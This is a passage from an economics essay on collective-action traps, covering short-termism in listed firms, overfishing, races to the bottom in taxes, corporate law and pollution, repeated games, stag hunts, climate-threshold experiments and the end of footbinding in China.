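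When the company was going to miss the forecast by 50 cents anyway, the chance that managers would accept the project was even lower, at 52 percent. Graham and colleagues had expected more managers to accept it once the target was out of reach. Fear of narrowly missing a target therefore can't be the whole explanation.

The survey's response rate was only about 10 percent, and what executives say they would do may differ from what they do. But few people would readily admit to a researcher that they destroy value, so the true figures may be higher. Most of the executives thought they were making the right choice, given how harshly the market punishes a missed target. An earlier survey by Poterba and Summers, cited in *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented*, found that companies demanded higher returns from new investments than their cost of capital would suggest.

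Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2014), in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, compared listed and private American companies between 2001 and 2011. They assumed that private companies face less short-term pressure, because a few people usually own them and often run them too. They matched each listed company with the private company closest to it in size in the same industry, which gave them a sample of 2,595 listed companies and 1,476 private ones.

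Each year the private companies added fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment, worth 6.8 percent of their total assets, compared with 3.7 percent for the listed ones. Asker and colleagues used sales growth as a sign of new opportunities, and found that private companies' investment responded to it 4.4 times as strongly as listed companies' did. There was no clear difference in responsiveness in industries where share prices didn't react to earnings news, but the difference grew as share prices reacted more. This fits Stein's argument, because managers gain more from inflating earnings when investors pay more attention to them.

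Companies choose whether to list, so listed and unlisted companies may differ in ways that nobody measured. To reduce this problem, Asker and colleagues also studied 90 companies that went public only to let existing owners sell shares, without raising new money. After listing, these companies invested less and responded less to new opportunities. But companies do not go public at random, and Asker and colleagues did not claim that listing caused the change.

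Other results point the opposite way. In the same data, the largest tenth of listed companies responded to opportunities more strongly than the private companies did, and most of the listed companies in the matched sample came from the smallest tenth. Gilje and Taillard found that listed natural-gas producers responded more to gas prices than private ones, although Asker and colleagues note that share prices in that industry react less to earnings news than in most. Bharath, Dittmar and Sivadasan found that manufacturers did not become more productive after buyers took them private. The database of private companies also lacks data on research spending, which managers say they would cut. Overall, the evidence of underinvestment is fairly good for smaller listed companies and weak for the largest.

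A 2014 study by Edmans, Fang and Lewellen came closer to testing Stein's π, the fraction of a manager's stock that he is about to sell. According to Asker and colleagues, it found that companies cut capital spending, research and advertising when their chief executives' shares were about to vest, meaning that the executives could soon sell them.

### What more patience can fix

A single owner solved the problem on the pasture, but single ownership isn't enough to protect the whales in Clark's example. The owner would conserve them only if he faced a lower interest rate or valued living whales beyond what they sell for. A government may meet both conditions, because it can discount the future less than a company does and can take account of citizens who want whales to exist. It could also limit the catch, and if the limit held, the owner's impatience wouldn't matter.

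The remedy for managers is to make their own interests depend less on this year's earnings. They could hold their shares for longer, or companies could report long-term spending separately so that investors can see when someone cuts it. Barriers to takeovers would also help in Stein's model, but they would weaken the market pressure that, in Jensen's view, stops managers from wasting shareholders' money. Jensen saw managers' complaints about this pressure as self-serving. Stein accepts that giving managers more freedom has advantages and disadvantages. None of these measures would stop overfishing by a family that owns its boat outright and has no shares to sell, because other boats would still take the fish it left.

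Noack and Costello tested how cheaper credit affects fishing when companies still compete for the same fish. Cheaper credit lowers the rate at which companies discount later catches, which gives them a reason to leave more fish. It also makes boats cheaper, which lets them catch more. Noack and Costello argued that the first effect matters only if companies that wait can expect to catch the fish later.

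One study used the zones, reaching 200 nautical miles from shore, in which coastal countries gained rights over the fish. These zones gave a country firm control over lobsters and oysters, which stay put, but little control over tuna, which swim between zones and into the high seas. A 1 percent increase in a country's credit reduced the fraction of the stock that it caught by 0.29 percent where control was secure, but raised that fraction by 0.16 percent where control was insecure. When credit expanded, only the fleets that targeted open-access stocks grew.

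This is good evidence that cheaper credit can speed up overfishing where rivals share the stock, though it is not a pure test of patience, because credit also pays for boats. Secure control isn't enough on its own either, since a country can manage its own waters badly, as Canada did with its cod. In Noack and Costello's simulation, raising credit everywhere to American levels reduced the number of overfished stocks by 7 percent, making every country's control fully secure reduced it by 13 percent, and doing both reduced it by 33 percent.

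## How competition lowers standards

If a protective standard costs money, one competitor may lower or drop it to get ahead, and the others may then do the same to catch up, which cancels the first competitor's advantage. This process is called a race to the bottom.

Suppose two dye works on a river, North and South, split 100 orders a year evenly. Each order sells for 20. Dyeing the cloth costs 10 and cleaning the waste water costs 2, which leaves a profit of 8. North stops cleaning its water and cuts its price to 18. It still earns 8 an order, and it takes 20 of South's 50 orders because its price is lower.

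| | South cleans | South stops |
|---|---|---|
| North cleans | North 400, South 400 | North 240, South 560 |
| North stops | North 560, South 240 | North 400, South 400 |

South's profit has fallen from 400 to 240, and South restores it by doing what North did. Each works then has 50 orders and a profit of 400, as before. North's advantage is gone, but the water stays dirty because either works would see its profit fall to 240 if it resumed cleaning alone.

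An extra animal on the pasture produced some beef, but North took its 20 extra orders from South. North gained an advantage over its rival, which both firms cannot have at once. This kind of competition can also lower standards with very few competitors. Two herders still earned most of what the pasture could yield, but two dye works are enough to end cleaning altogether.

The buyers now save 200 a year between them. If the waste does 500 worth of damage downstream, the race has cost people as a whole 300. If it does only 100, they are better off, and the old standard was too expensive. Schelling made the related point that a group that restrains its members may be a gang of racketeers enforcing silence or a set of companies organising a monopoly, in which case outsiders should hope it fails.

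The dye works themselves have lost nothing so far. If the dirty river also costs each owner 50, they end up with 350 each, which makes their game a prisoner's dilemma. Both owners would then welcome a rule that made them clean the water, but they wouldn't if all the damage fell on other people.

### Hockey helmets

In 1969 Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury when an opponent hit him with a stick. Hardly any professional hockey players wore helmets, and Schelling used a *Newsweek* report on the injury to ask why. Some players were vain, some feared ridicule, and many believed that a helmet would make them play worse. One player said that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't "because the other guys don't". He added that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear them and nobody would mind. Another Boston player, Don Awrey, said after seeing Green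 that he would wear one whatever anybody said, but Schelling noted that television viewers in Boston could see he wasn't wearing one.

If a helmet slows a player slightly, playing without one gives him an edge over opponents who wear them. Once nobody wears a helmet, that edge is gone and players suffer more injuries. A rule requiring helmets removes the disadvantage of wearing one, because opponents have to wear them too. Schelling added that a rule removes the embarrassment. A player who chooses to wear a helmet may look timid, but nobody thinks a baseball batter is timid for wearing a helmet his league requires.

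Schelling's evidence that players wanted a helmet rule came from one unnamed player. A column in the Taipei Times (2005) went further and said that players almost always favour such a rule in secret ballots. The story works better as an illustration than as proof, partly because it mixes two motives. A player who thinks helmets slow him down will take his off whenever the rule lapses, while one who only fears ridicule will keep his on once enough others wear them. Most players already wore helmets when the National Hockey League made them compulsory for new players in 1979, which is hard to explain if playing without one was a clear advantage.

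### Towns that compete for capital

Governments can lower standards in the same way, and economists have worked this out most fully for taxes. *Pigou, Tiebout, Property Taxation, and the Underprovision of Local Public Goods* (Zodrow and Mieszkowski, 1986) models a country made up of many small, identical towns. Each town has a fixed amount of land and pays for public services by taxing the capital invested there, such as machines. The country's total stock of capital is also fixed, but its owners move it to wherever it earns the most after tax.

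Suppose a town has 1,000 machines and taxes each at 10. The council considers raising the tax by 0.10, which would bring in 100 more if every machine stayed. But it expects 4 machines to leave, which would reduce revenue by about 40, so it would gain only about 60. Residents' private income would still fall by 100, because the land they own would earn less. They would therefore give up about 1.67 of private income for each extra 1 of services.

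More generally, if the tax is T, the town has K machines and φ machines leave for each increase of 1 in the tax, an extra 1 of services costs residents

1/(1 − Tφ/K)

With φ at 40, the cost is 1/(1 − 0.4), or 1.67. A council that serves its residents well stops raising the tax when one more unit of services is worth 1.67 to them, even though producing that unit costs only 1.

If every town raises its tax by 0.10 together, owners gain nothing by moving their machines to another town. Each town collects the full 100, and its residents, who own equal shares of the country's capital, lose 100 as owners. They therefore pay 1 for each additional 1 of services. Every town would gain from a joint increase, even though each had good reason not to raise its tax alone. John Wilson published a similar model in the same year. Brueckner, summarising later models, attributes the shortage of services to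 governments' reluctance to drive capital away.

The formula also shows why competition leaves tax rates too low but still above zero. If T is close to 0, a town loses almost no revenue when a machine leaves, so an extra unit of services costs residents barely more than 1. The shortage of services also depends on the towns having no better tax. Zodrow and Mieszkowski show that if towns could charge every resident a fixed sum, they would leave capital untaxed and provide the right amount of services.

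Some economists doubt that governments serve residents as faithfully as these councils do. Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued in 1980 that governments tend to tax too much if nothing stops them, and that competition for mobile taxpayers usefully restrains them. If they are right, lower rates could be an improvement. The model shows only that competition pushes rates below what a well-meaning government would choose.

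### When nobody calculates

North's owner and the town council both worked out what would pay. Competition can lower standards even when no one makes that calculation, because it affects which firms survive.

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that firms survive if they make a profit and disappear if they make losses, whatever their owners intended. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which had petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road would still be driving. An observer might credit them with foresight, though they had just been lucky. Alchian added that firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, so a profitable practice spreads even if no one knows why it is profitable.

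Suppose half of an industry's output comes from firms that keep a costly standard and grow by 2 percent a year, and the other half comes from firms that ignore it and grow by 7 percent. The first group's share of output falls to 28 percent after 20 years and 8 percent after 50, even though no firm has abandoned the standard. If struggling firms copy the fast-growing ones, the standard disappears sooner.

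The writer Scott Alexander made this idea popular in his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, the source of much of the discussion of "multipolar traps". Moloch is a god from the Hebrew Bible to whom people sacrificed children, and Alexander took the name from an Allen Ginsberg poem. In one of his examples, rats on a crowded island give up making art, because any group that looks for food instead will outbreed the artists. He argued that whenever rivals compete for one thing and can get more of it by sacrificing another, those who make the sacrifice win. The others follow or die out, and the survivors end up in the same relative position as before, without what they gave up.

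A reply, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, argues that Alexander is too pessimistic because he assumes people are completely selfish, and that the outcome would change if they were only 95 percent selfish. It might not change under the strongest competition, because Alchian's firms go under if they lose money, whatever their motives. But a little unselfishness can help by weakening the competition, for instance if some customers pay more for cloth from a clean factory or some voters insist on inspections.

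Alchian's argument implies a limit on how far standards fall, because a firm needs a profit to survive but not the largest possible profit. A company with loyal customers, a patent or few rivals can keep a costly standard for decades, as can one whose rivals don't compete hard. The pressure to lower standards is greatest where margins are thin and buyers switch easily.

He also warned that survival can be a matter of luck. If two million Parisians paired off and tossed coins all day, with each pair stopping once both players had won the same number of tosses, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. Similarly, a firm may drop a standard and flourish for some other reason, and its rivals may copy the change anyway.

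The argument also holds only if buyers don't reward firms for keeping the standard. If customers can see that a firm keeps it and will pay more than the added cost, that firm grows and others adopt the standard too. Alexander accepted this, writing that a coffee grower can't let quality slip far without losing customers, but can use a pesticide that makes them ill as long as they don't know about it.

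### Corporate taxes since 1980

Tax rates on company profits have fallen much as the tax-competition model predicts. The Tax Foundation, an American research group, puts the average official rate at 40.18 percent in 1980 and 23.58 percent in 2025. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, covers a different set of countries in its *Corporate Tax Statistics* (2026), which gives an average of 28.0 percent in 2000 and 21.2 percent in both 2020 and 2026.

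Revenue has not collapsed as tax rates have fallen. In low-income countries it rose from 0.8 percent of national output in 2000 to 3.1 percent in 2023, close to the 3.6 percent in high-income countries. According to the Tax Foundation, governments generally made up for lower rates by cutting deductions and other reliefs. The figures are good evidence of a race to lower tax rates, but much weaker evidence that the race left public services short of money. They also can't show what governments would have collected without competition.

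In 2021 more than 135 countries and territories agreed on a minimum tax of 15 percent for multinational companies with revenue above €750 million. If a French company books €100 million of profit in a country that doesn't tax it, France can collect up to €15 million on that profit. If France doesn't, other countries where the company operates can. The low-tax country can also collect the money first, through a top-up tax of its own. Once other countries will tax the profit anyway, a zero rate no longer attracts the company, and the low-tax country loses revenue it could have collected.

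Low-tax countries responded as this reasoning suggests. By 2025, nine of the 18 countries with rates below 15 percent had adopted their own top-up taxes, as had six of the 15 with no general corporate tax, including Bermuda, Jersey and the Bahamas. The Irish Times reported in *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026) that Ireland expects the tax to raise €5 billion next year. In *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026), a Guernsey official puts the share of multinationals leaving the island because of the tax increase at under 10 percent.

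The minimum tax can't be the main reason rates stopped falling, because they had levelled off by about 2020, before countries had agreed on it. It may help keep them from falling again, though the United States has weakened it. Donald Trump withdrew the country from the agreement in January 2025 and threatened to retaliate against countries that applied it to American companies, according to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*. Under a compromise reached in January 2026, groups with an American parent are exempt from the two rules that let other countries tax profits booked elsewhere, but they still owe any top-up tax in the country where they book the profit, according to the accounting firm EY (2026).

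That exemption restores some of the incentive to attract companies with low taxes. If Bermuda repealed its top-up tax, France could not collect the difference from an American company, though the company would still face America's own minimum tax. Governments can also compete by offering refundable tax credits, which the rules allow. The Tax Foundation reports that some are considering them to attract the same companies. Such credits would weaken the minimum rate, because a government could collect 15 percent and hand part of it back.

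### Delaware and the price of a share

An American company can register in any state, regardless of where it operates, and that state sets most of the rules for how managers must treat shareholders. Around 1900, New Jersey was the most popular choice. In 1913 it tightened its law under Governor Woodrow Wilson, and companies moved their registrations to Delaware, which had copied New Jersey's earlier, looser rules. New Jersey repealed most of the changes within a few years, but the companies did not return. Most of the largest American companies are now registered in Delaware, and the fees they pay make up a large part of the state's budget.

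William Cary, a former head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in 1974 that Delaware had won a race for the bottom. Managers choose where to register their companies, so a state that wants the registration fees has a reason to write laws that favour managers over shareholders. He called for national minimum standards.

Ralph Winter, a law professor at Yale, answered in 1977 that managers can't ignore shareholders so easily. If Delaware's law let managers cheat shareholders, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies. Those companies would pay more to raise money, and a buyer could take one over cheaply, move it to a state with better laws and profit when its share price rose. States would then compete to offer laws that shareholders liked.

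Cary and Winter agreed that states compete for companies but disagreed about whether share prices reflect the quality of the law. Robert Daines found in 2001 that Delaware companies had been worth more than similar companies elsewhere between 1981 and 1996, which supports Winter. But Guhan Subramanian found in 2004 that in the 1990s the difference existed only among small companies, and that it disappeared after 1996. The difference may also exist because better-run companies prefer Delaware. This evidence suggests that Delaware's law did not greatly harm shareholders overall, though Cary could still be right about particular rules. Takeover rules are the clearest example, since managers can lose their jobs when their company is taken over. Many states passed laws in the 1980s that made hostile takeovers harder, which also weakened the threat of takeover that Winter's argument relied on.

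Delaware still reacts when companies leave. Tesla moved its registration to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package, and some other companies left too. In 2025 Delaware made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals between a company and its controlling shareholder. This shows how quickly a state may change its law to keep companies. Supporters of the change said the courts had become unpredictable, however, so the old rule was not necessarily better.

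### Pollution rules that did not fall

In 2007, the political scientist David Konisky tested whether American states race to the bottom in enforcing pollution law. National law sets many of the limits, but states do much of the inspecting and punishing. Konisky examined how strictly states enforced the rules on air, water and hazardous waste between 1985 and 2000. In a race to the bottom, a state should relax enforcement when the states it competes with for investment are more lenient, but it has no such reason to tighten enforcement when they are stricter. He found that states did respond to their competitors, but without this asymmetry.

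The most likely explanation is that stricter inspection costs a factory less than moving would. In the tax-competition model, this means φ is small. A governor who relaxes enforcement to attract a factory can also lose the votes of residents who breathe the air. National limits may have helped too, by leaving states less room to undercut each other, so Konisky's result doesn't show what states would do without national law.

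Another political scientist, David Vogel, described how standards can rise, which he called the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). California had stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and national law let it keep them. The market was too large for carmakers to give up, so they developed cleaner cars. In 1990 Congress raised the national limits to California's level and allowed California to go further. Vogel found something similar in Europe, where German carmakers that already met American standards supported stricter European ones. They had paid for the technology, and a common rule would make their rivals pay for it too.

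California's rule applied to every car sold there, so a carmaker could not have avoided it by moving its factory to Nevada. A rule on how factories treat their waste usually applies only to factories inside the border, so a company can move its factory elsewhere and keep selling to the same customers. The minimum tax has some of the advantage of California's rule, because it applies to a company's profit wherever the company books it.

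Market size matters as well. If one of the small towns in the tax-competition model had set its own exhaust limit, carmakers could have stopped selling there. The rule also has to withstand political opposition. California needed national permission, and in June 2025 Congress and the president revoked it for several of the state's newest vehicle rules.

Without a rule, a standard can rise only if the people competitors want to attract benefit from it and can tell who meets it. Investors can read Delaware's statutes before buying shares, but the dye works' customers can't tell whether it pollutes the river, and most of them don't live beside it. The "race to the top" that some AI developers hope to start on safety would need customers, investors or employees who can judge how safe each company is and will leave the careless ones.

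## Why no one can stop alone

Ada and Ben can both see that they keep too many animals, but neither gains by cutting back alone. Adding animals is each herder's dominant strategy in the table, but the table covers only one season. If they share the pasture for years, each can decide whether to hold back next season based on what the other does now.

### What a threat of retaliation can do

The payoffs in any one season are the same as before.

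| Prisoner's dilemma | Ben holds back | Ben adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ada holds back | Ada 3, Ben 3 | Ada 0, Ben 5 |
| Ada adds | Ada 5, Ben 0 | Ada 1, Ben 1 |

Suppose each herder holds back until the other adds animals, and after that adds animals in every season. Ada weights a payoff one season later by her discount factor, δ. If both hold back forever, she gets

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

If she adds, she gets 5 once and then 1 in every later season, which is worth

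5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both amounts by 1 − δ shows that holding back is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5, she gains 2 now by cheating and loses 2 in every later season, and the discounted losses add up to 2, the same as the gain.

Even a patient player can have a low δ if the game is likely to end soon. If Ada cares about next season as much as this one, but there is a 60 percent chance that the pasture will close before then, she should weight next season by 0.4, which is too low for the threat to restrain her.

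Ben also has to notice. If Ada can cheat for k seasons before he finds out, she gets 5 in each of them and 1 afterwards, and the condition becomes

3 ≥ 5 − 4δᵏ, or δᵏ ≥ 0.5

| Seasons before Ben finds out | Lowest δ at which Ada holds back |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

The threat can still restrain a patient herder when inspection is slow. At a δ of 0.95, it works even if Ben needs 13 seasons to notice, but at 0.8 he must notice within three. Delay matters wherever rivals can hide what they are doing, as AI companies can with models they haven't released.

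### More herders and unclear signals

Adding herders makes the condition harder to meet. Suppose five herders share the pasture on which each animal earns 120 − G. If they hold the total to 60, each keeps 12 animals and earns 720. A herder who cheats while the others hold back does best with 36 animals, earning 1,296. Once everyone retaliates, each earns 400. The cheater gains 576 now and loses 320 in every later season, so δ must be at least 576/(576 + 320), or about 0.64. The minimum is 0.53 with two herders and 0.77 with eleven.

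Mistakes also become more common as the group grows. If each herder accidentally lets extra animals out in one season out of a hundred, two herders will go 50 seasons on average before permanent retaliation begins, while twenty herders will go between five and six.

Parties to an agreement sometimes can't tell whether anyone has cheated. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied this problem among companies that secretly agree to keep prices high by producing less. Each company sees the market price but not its rivals' output, so a low price may mean that someone cheated or only that customers bought less. Clarke (1983) likewise noted that apparent cheating may be only an outlying observation. In Green and Porter's model, the companies respond to any price below a set level by competing at full strength for a while before returning to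 restraint. Price wars therefore break out when demand is weak, even though no one cheats. The companies still have to respond to low prices, because cheating would be profitable if they ignored them.

On the pasture, herders can mistake a drought for cheating. Suppose δ is 0.9, and grass runs short whenever someone cheats and in one season in ten when both herders hold back. If the herders respond to thin grass by retaliating forever, restraint is worth a discounted average of about 2.05 a season to each of them, instead of 3. If they retaliate for two seasons and then forgive, it is worth 2.7. If they retaliated for only one season, a herder would gain by cheating.

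In a large group, retaliation also harms people who cooperated. When one of twenty herders cheats and the rest respond by adding animals, they harm each other as much as they harm the cheat. According to Henrich and Boyd (2001), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled such repeated games in 1988 and found that natural selection is unlikely to favour cooperation in groups larger than about ten, unless the members are close relatives. Fining or snubbing only the cheat avoids this problem. Irwin's *Implications for climate-change policy of research on cooperation in social dilemmas* recommends letting cooperators punish defectors while still cooperating themselves, and telling the public sooner who is cooperating.

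Patience does not guarantee cooperation. If Ada expects Ben to add animals every season whatever she does, her best reply is to add them too, however patient she is. Permanent overgrazing is therefore an equilibrium at every value of δ. When δ is above 0.5, mutual restraint is also an equilibrium, and at high values so are many other arrangements, such as taking turns to overgraze. The theory shows which outcomes could last once people expect them, but not which one they will expect.

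### Stag hunts and games of chicken

Suppose δ is 0.75 and each herder chooses once between two plans: holding back until the other cheats, or adding animals every season. If both choose the first plan, each averages 3 a season. If both choose the second, each averages 1. If they choose differently, the one who starts by holding back averages 0.75 and the other averages 2. The threat means that adding is no longer a dominant strategy for Ada. If she expects the other herder to choose the first plan, she averages 3 by choosing it too and only 2 by adding.

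A game with payoffs in this order is a stag hunt. Restraint is the best choice if the others restrain themselves, and the worst if they don't. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Changing the 5 in Ada and Ben's table to a 2 turns their single-season game into a stag hunt.

| Stag hunt | Ben holds back | Ben adds |
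|---|---|---|
| Ada holds back | Ada 3, Ben 3 | Ada 0, Ben 2 |
| Ada adds | Ada 2, Ben 0 | Ada 1, Ben 1 |

Both mutual restraint and mutual overgrazing are equilibria here. Ada wants to hold back if she thinks Ben is at least 50 percent likely to do so. A believable promise is enough, because neither of them then has a reason to cheat. Assurance is harder to get in a larger group. If restraint pays only when ten other herders all hold back, and each is 90 percent reliable, the chance that all of them do is 35 percent, so Ada adds animals even though nearly everyone means well.

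Runge (1981), in *Common Property Externalities*, argued that the tragedy of the commons is an "assurance problem" of this kind and not a prisoner's dilemma. He reasoned that a herder's gain from an extra animal depends on how many the others keep, so the best herd size depends on what they do. He also blamed overgrazing in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, on the breakdown of common rights that had once governed grazing there.

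Runge is right that many herders lack a dominant strategy, but that isn't enough to make their game a stag hunt. On the pasture with 120 − G, Ada's best herd size also depends on Ben's, but it rises when his falls. Assurance works only where one herder's restraint makes restraint more attractive to the others, as when a pasture recovers only if everyone rests it.

In a third game, chicken, each player wants the other to give way, and mutual refusal is the worst outcome for both. Suppose the original payoffs stay the same, except that the pasture is ruined if both herders add animals, leaving each with −2 instead of 1.

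| Chicken | Ben holds back | Ben adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ada holds back | Ada 3, Ben 3 | Ada 0, Ben 5 |
| Ada adds | Ada 5, Ben 0 | Ada −2, Ben −2 |

If Ada is sure that Ben will add animals, she holds back, since 0 is better than −2. If she is sure he will hold back, she adds. Each therefore tries to look unable to hold back. Ada might sign a contract to deliver more beef than her herd can supply and make sure Ben hears about it. But if both sign such contracts, they ruin the pasture. When neither knows what the other will do, there is also an equilibrium in which each adds animals half the time. Both then add in one season out of four, on average, and ruin the pasture.

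If Ada learns for certain that Ben will hold back, she holds back too in a stag hunt, but she adds animals in a prisoner's dilemma or a game of chicken. In a prisoner's dilemma, only a change in the payoffs helps, such as a fine or the prospect of retaliation. In chicken, the herders already agree that someone must yield, but they need a way to settle who, perhaps by taking turns or drawing lots. Anyone who says that everyone would stop if they trusted each other is claiming that the game is a stag hunt. That claim needs evidence about what a player would gain by cheating on people who hold back.

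### When disaster has a threshold

On the pasture with 120 − G, the harm grows gradually with each extra animal. Other resources collapse when total use passes a certain point. The economist Scott Barrett argues that if this threshold is known, it can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which the players want to match each other's choices, as in a stag hunt. He writes that if avoiding the disaster is worth much more than it costs, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe".

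The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran an experiment on this in 2008 with 30 groups of six students. Each student received €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared climate account in each of ten rounds. If a group's account reached €120, its members kept their remaining money. If it fell short, they had a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance of losing that money, depending on the group. Five of the ten groups facing a 90 percent risk reached the target, compared with one of the ten facing 50 percent and none of the ten facing 10 percent.

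Missing the target was sensible for the last set of groups. A student who paid a fair share of €20 kept €20, while one who paid nothing and took a 10 percent risk of losing everything kept €36 on average. At a 50 percent risk, both choices left an average of €20. The groups had a clear reason to succeed only at 90 percent, where paying nothing left an average of €4, and half of them still failed. Milinski's students could not discuss a plan.

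In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), 400 students played in groups of ten. They could propose a target and pledge a contribution before paying, but neither was binding. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. Without a threshold, this is a prisoner's dilemma, because a €0.10 chip brings the group €0.50 but returns only €0.05 to its buyer.

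Barrett and Dannenberg then added a disaster. If a group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. A student who expects the other nine to buy 15 chips each is better off spending €6 on his own 15 than losing €15. If he expects the others to buy nothing, he keeps his money, because he can't reach 150 alone. Everyone buying 15 chips and everyone buying none are both equilibria, and everyone prefers the first.

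In some groups a spinning wheel set the size of the loss, the threshold or both after the students had paid.

| Threshold | Loss per person | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Groups coped with uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be, but failed when they were unsure how many chips they needed to prevent it. Once a group has bought 100 chips, each additional chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to each member, on top of the usual €0.05 each member receives per chip. A chip that costs its buyer €1 is therefore worth €2 to the group but only €0.20 to the buyer. The group should buy 200 chips, but each member would rather leave the expensive ones to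 someone else.

The students also kept their promises less often when the threshold was uncertain. When they knew the threshold, 98 percent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, and each of the two failures came from one person who bought far fewer. When only the threshold was uncertain, groups proposed more chips, 166 on average, but 82 percent of the students bought fewer than they had pledged. Many still bought exactly the ten cheap ones, although the theory predicted that nobody would buy any.

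How much uncertainty groups can face before cooperation breaks down depends on the stakes. At these prices, the last expensive chip pays for itself only if the possible thresholds span fewer than about 16 chips, and in the experiment they spanned 100. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested groups on both sides of such a dividing line and found that behaviour changed sharply around it, as the theory predicts. Groups still cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none, according to the summary of earlier experiments in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

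Students risking €15 are in a very different position from governments negotiating over their economies, and the experiment gave all ten players the same costs and losses. But the reasoning isn't specific to climate. Many fish stocks can't recover if they fall below a certain size, and nobody knows exactly what that size is, so a fleet can't count on fear of collapse to stop its rivals from fishing.

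People can create the penalty themselves when there is no clear natural one. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. The treaty restricts trade with countries that don't join. A country will want to join if it expects the others to join and would lose more from the restrictions than it would gain by continuing to pollute.

### How Chinese families stopped binding feet

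For about a thousand years, Chinese mothers bent their young daughters' smaller toes under the foot and bandaged it tightly for years to keep it about four inches long. Many girls suffered infections, and some died. *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie, 1996) explains the custom as a stag hunt among parents. Families believed that a girl with natural feet would not find a good husband, so even parents who hated the practice bound their daughters' feet. Those parents would have preferred that nobody in their district did it, but they expected that stopping alone would hurt their daughter's chances of a good marriage.

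Mackie compares the parents to drivers. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967 by having everyone change at the same hour. A religious party in Pakistan told the pious to drive on the right while everyone else drove on the left, and withdrew the order within two weeks, after several serious accidents.

China's Manchu rulers tried to abolish footbinding in 1665, with harsh penalties, and failed. In 1874 missionaries founded a society whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Chinese reformers adopted the pledge, and the Anti-Footbinding Society they founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. Mackie reports that in Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the proportion with bound feet fell from 99 percent in 1889 to 94 percent in 1899 and zero in 1919. These figures must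 describe girls and not all women, since many women with bound feet were still alive in 1919.

He explains the speed with a diagram borrowed from Schelling. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a family has 100 others in its marriage market, and the value of each choice depends on how many of them leave their daughters' feet natural.

| Others who leave feet natural | Value of binding | Value of natural feet |
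|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 |
| 40 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 2 | 6 |

A family that stops alone falls from 0 to −4. But 40 families that stop together are no worse off, and each family that joins them makes the members better off, so they have a reason to recruit. Once more than 50 families have stopped, natural feet are the better choice even for families that never took a pledge, and the rest soon stop too.

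Persuasion makes the tipping point easier to reach. If campaigners convince parents that binding is worth 1 less than they thought and natural feet 1 more, the two choices become equal at 25 families. An association of 40 is then large enough to tip the whole district. Campaigners in China did both, telling parents about the harm and pointing out that no other country bound women's feet.

Mackie thought members would no longer be tempted to break the pledge once there were enough of them to be better off. In his own diagram, though, binding is still slightly better for a family until the tipping point. Between 40 and 50 families, members need another reason to keep the pledge, and in his account they have one, because a family that broke a public promise lost its honour. The promise about sons also helped by giving girls with natural feet husbands who were no longer available to girls with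 bound feet, much as the Montreal Protocol shuts outsiders out of trade.

The anthropologists Bossen and Gates interviewed the last generations of women with bound feet, and their book *Bound Feet, Young Hands* instead connects the custom to girls' work. A girl who could not easily walk would sit and spin, and her family sold the thread. On this account, footbinding ended when factory cloth became so cheap that hand-spinning no longer paid. Each family then had its own reason to stop and did not need to wait for its neighbours, so there would have been no trap to escape.

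Gates also told Mackie that the women she surveyed almost never remembered any campaign against the practice. He answered that the associations could have influenced villages indirectly, through the example of richer families. He also doubted that economic development explained the change, because a missionary had reported in 1865 that only poverty kept some families from binding. This suggests that growing wealth should have spread the custom.

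*Economic correlates of footbinding* (Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips, 2018) analysed interviews with about 7,500 women born before 1943 in 12 inland provinces. Girls who made goods for sale were more likely to have had their feet bound, but this link held only in Sichuan and failed a statistical check in the other provinces. Girls with bound feet also did not spin more per day than other girls, which counts against the idea that parents bound feet to get more work out of them. Girls who had heard of a government ban were just as likely to have had their feet bound as those who had not. That result is about bans, not pledges, and Mackie also thought bans had mostly failed.

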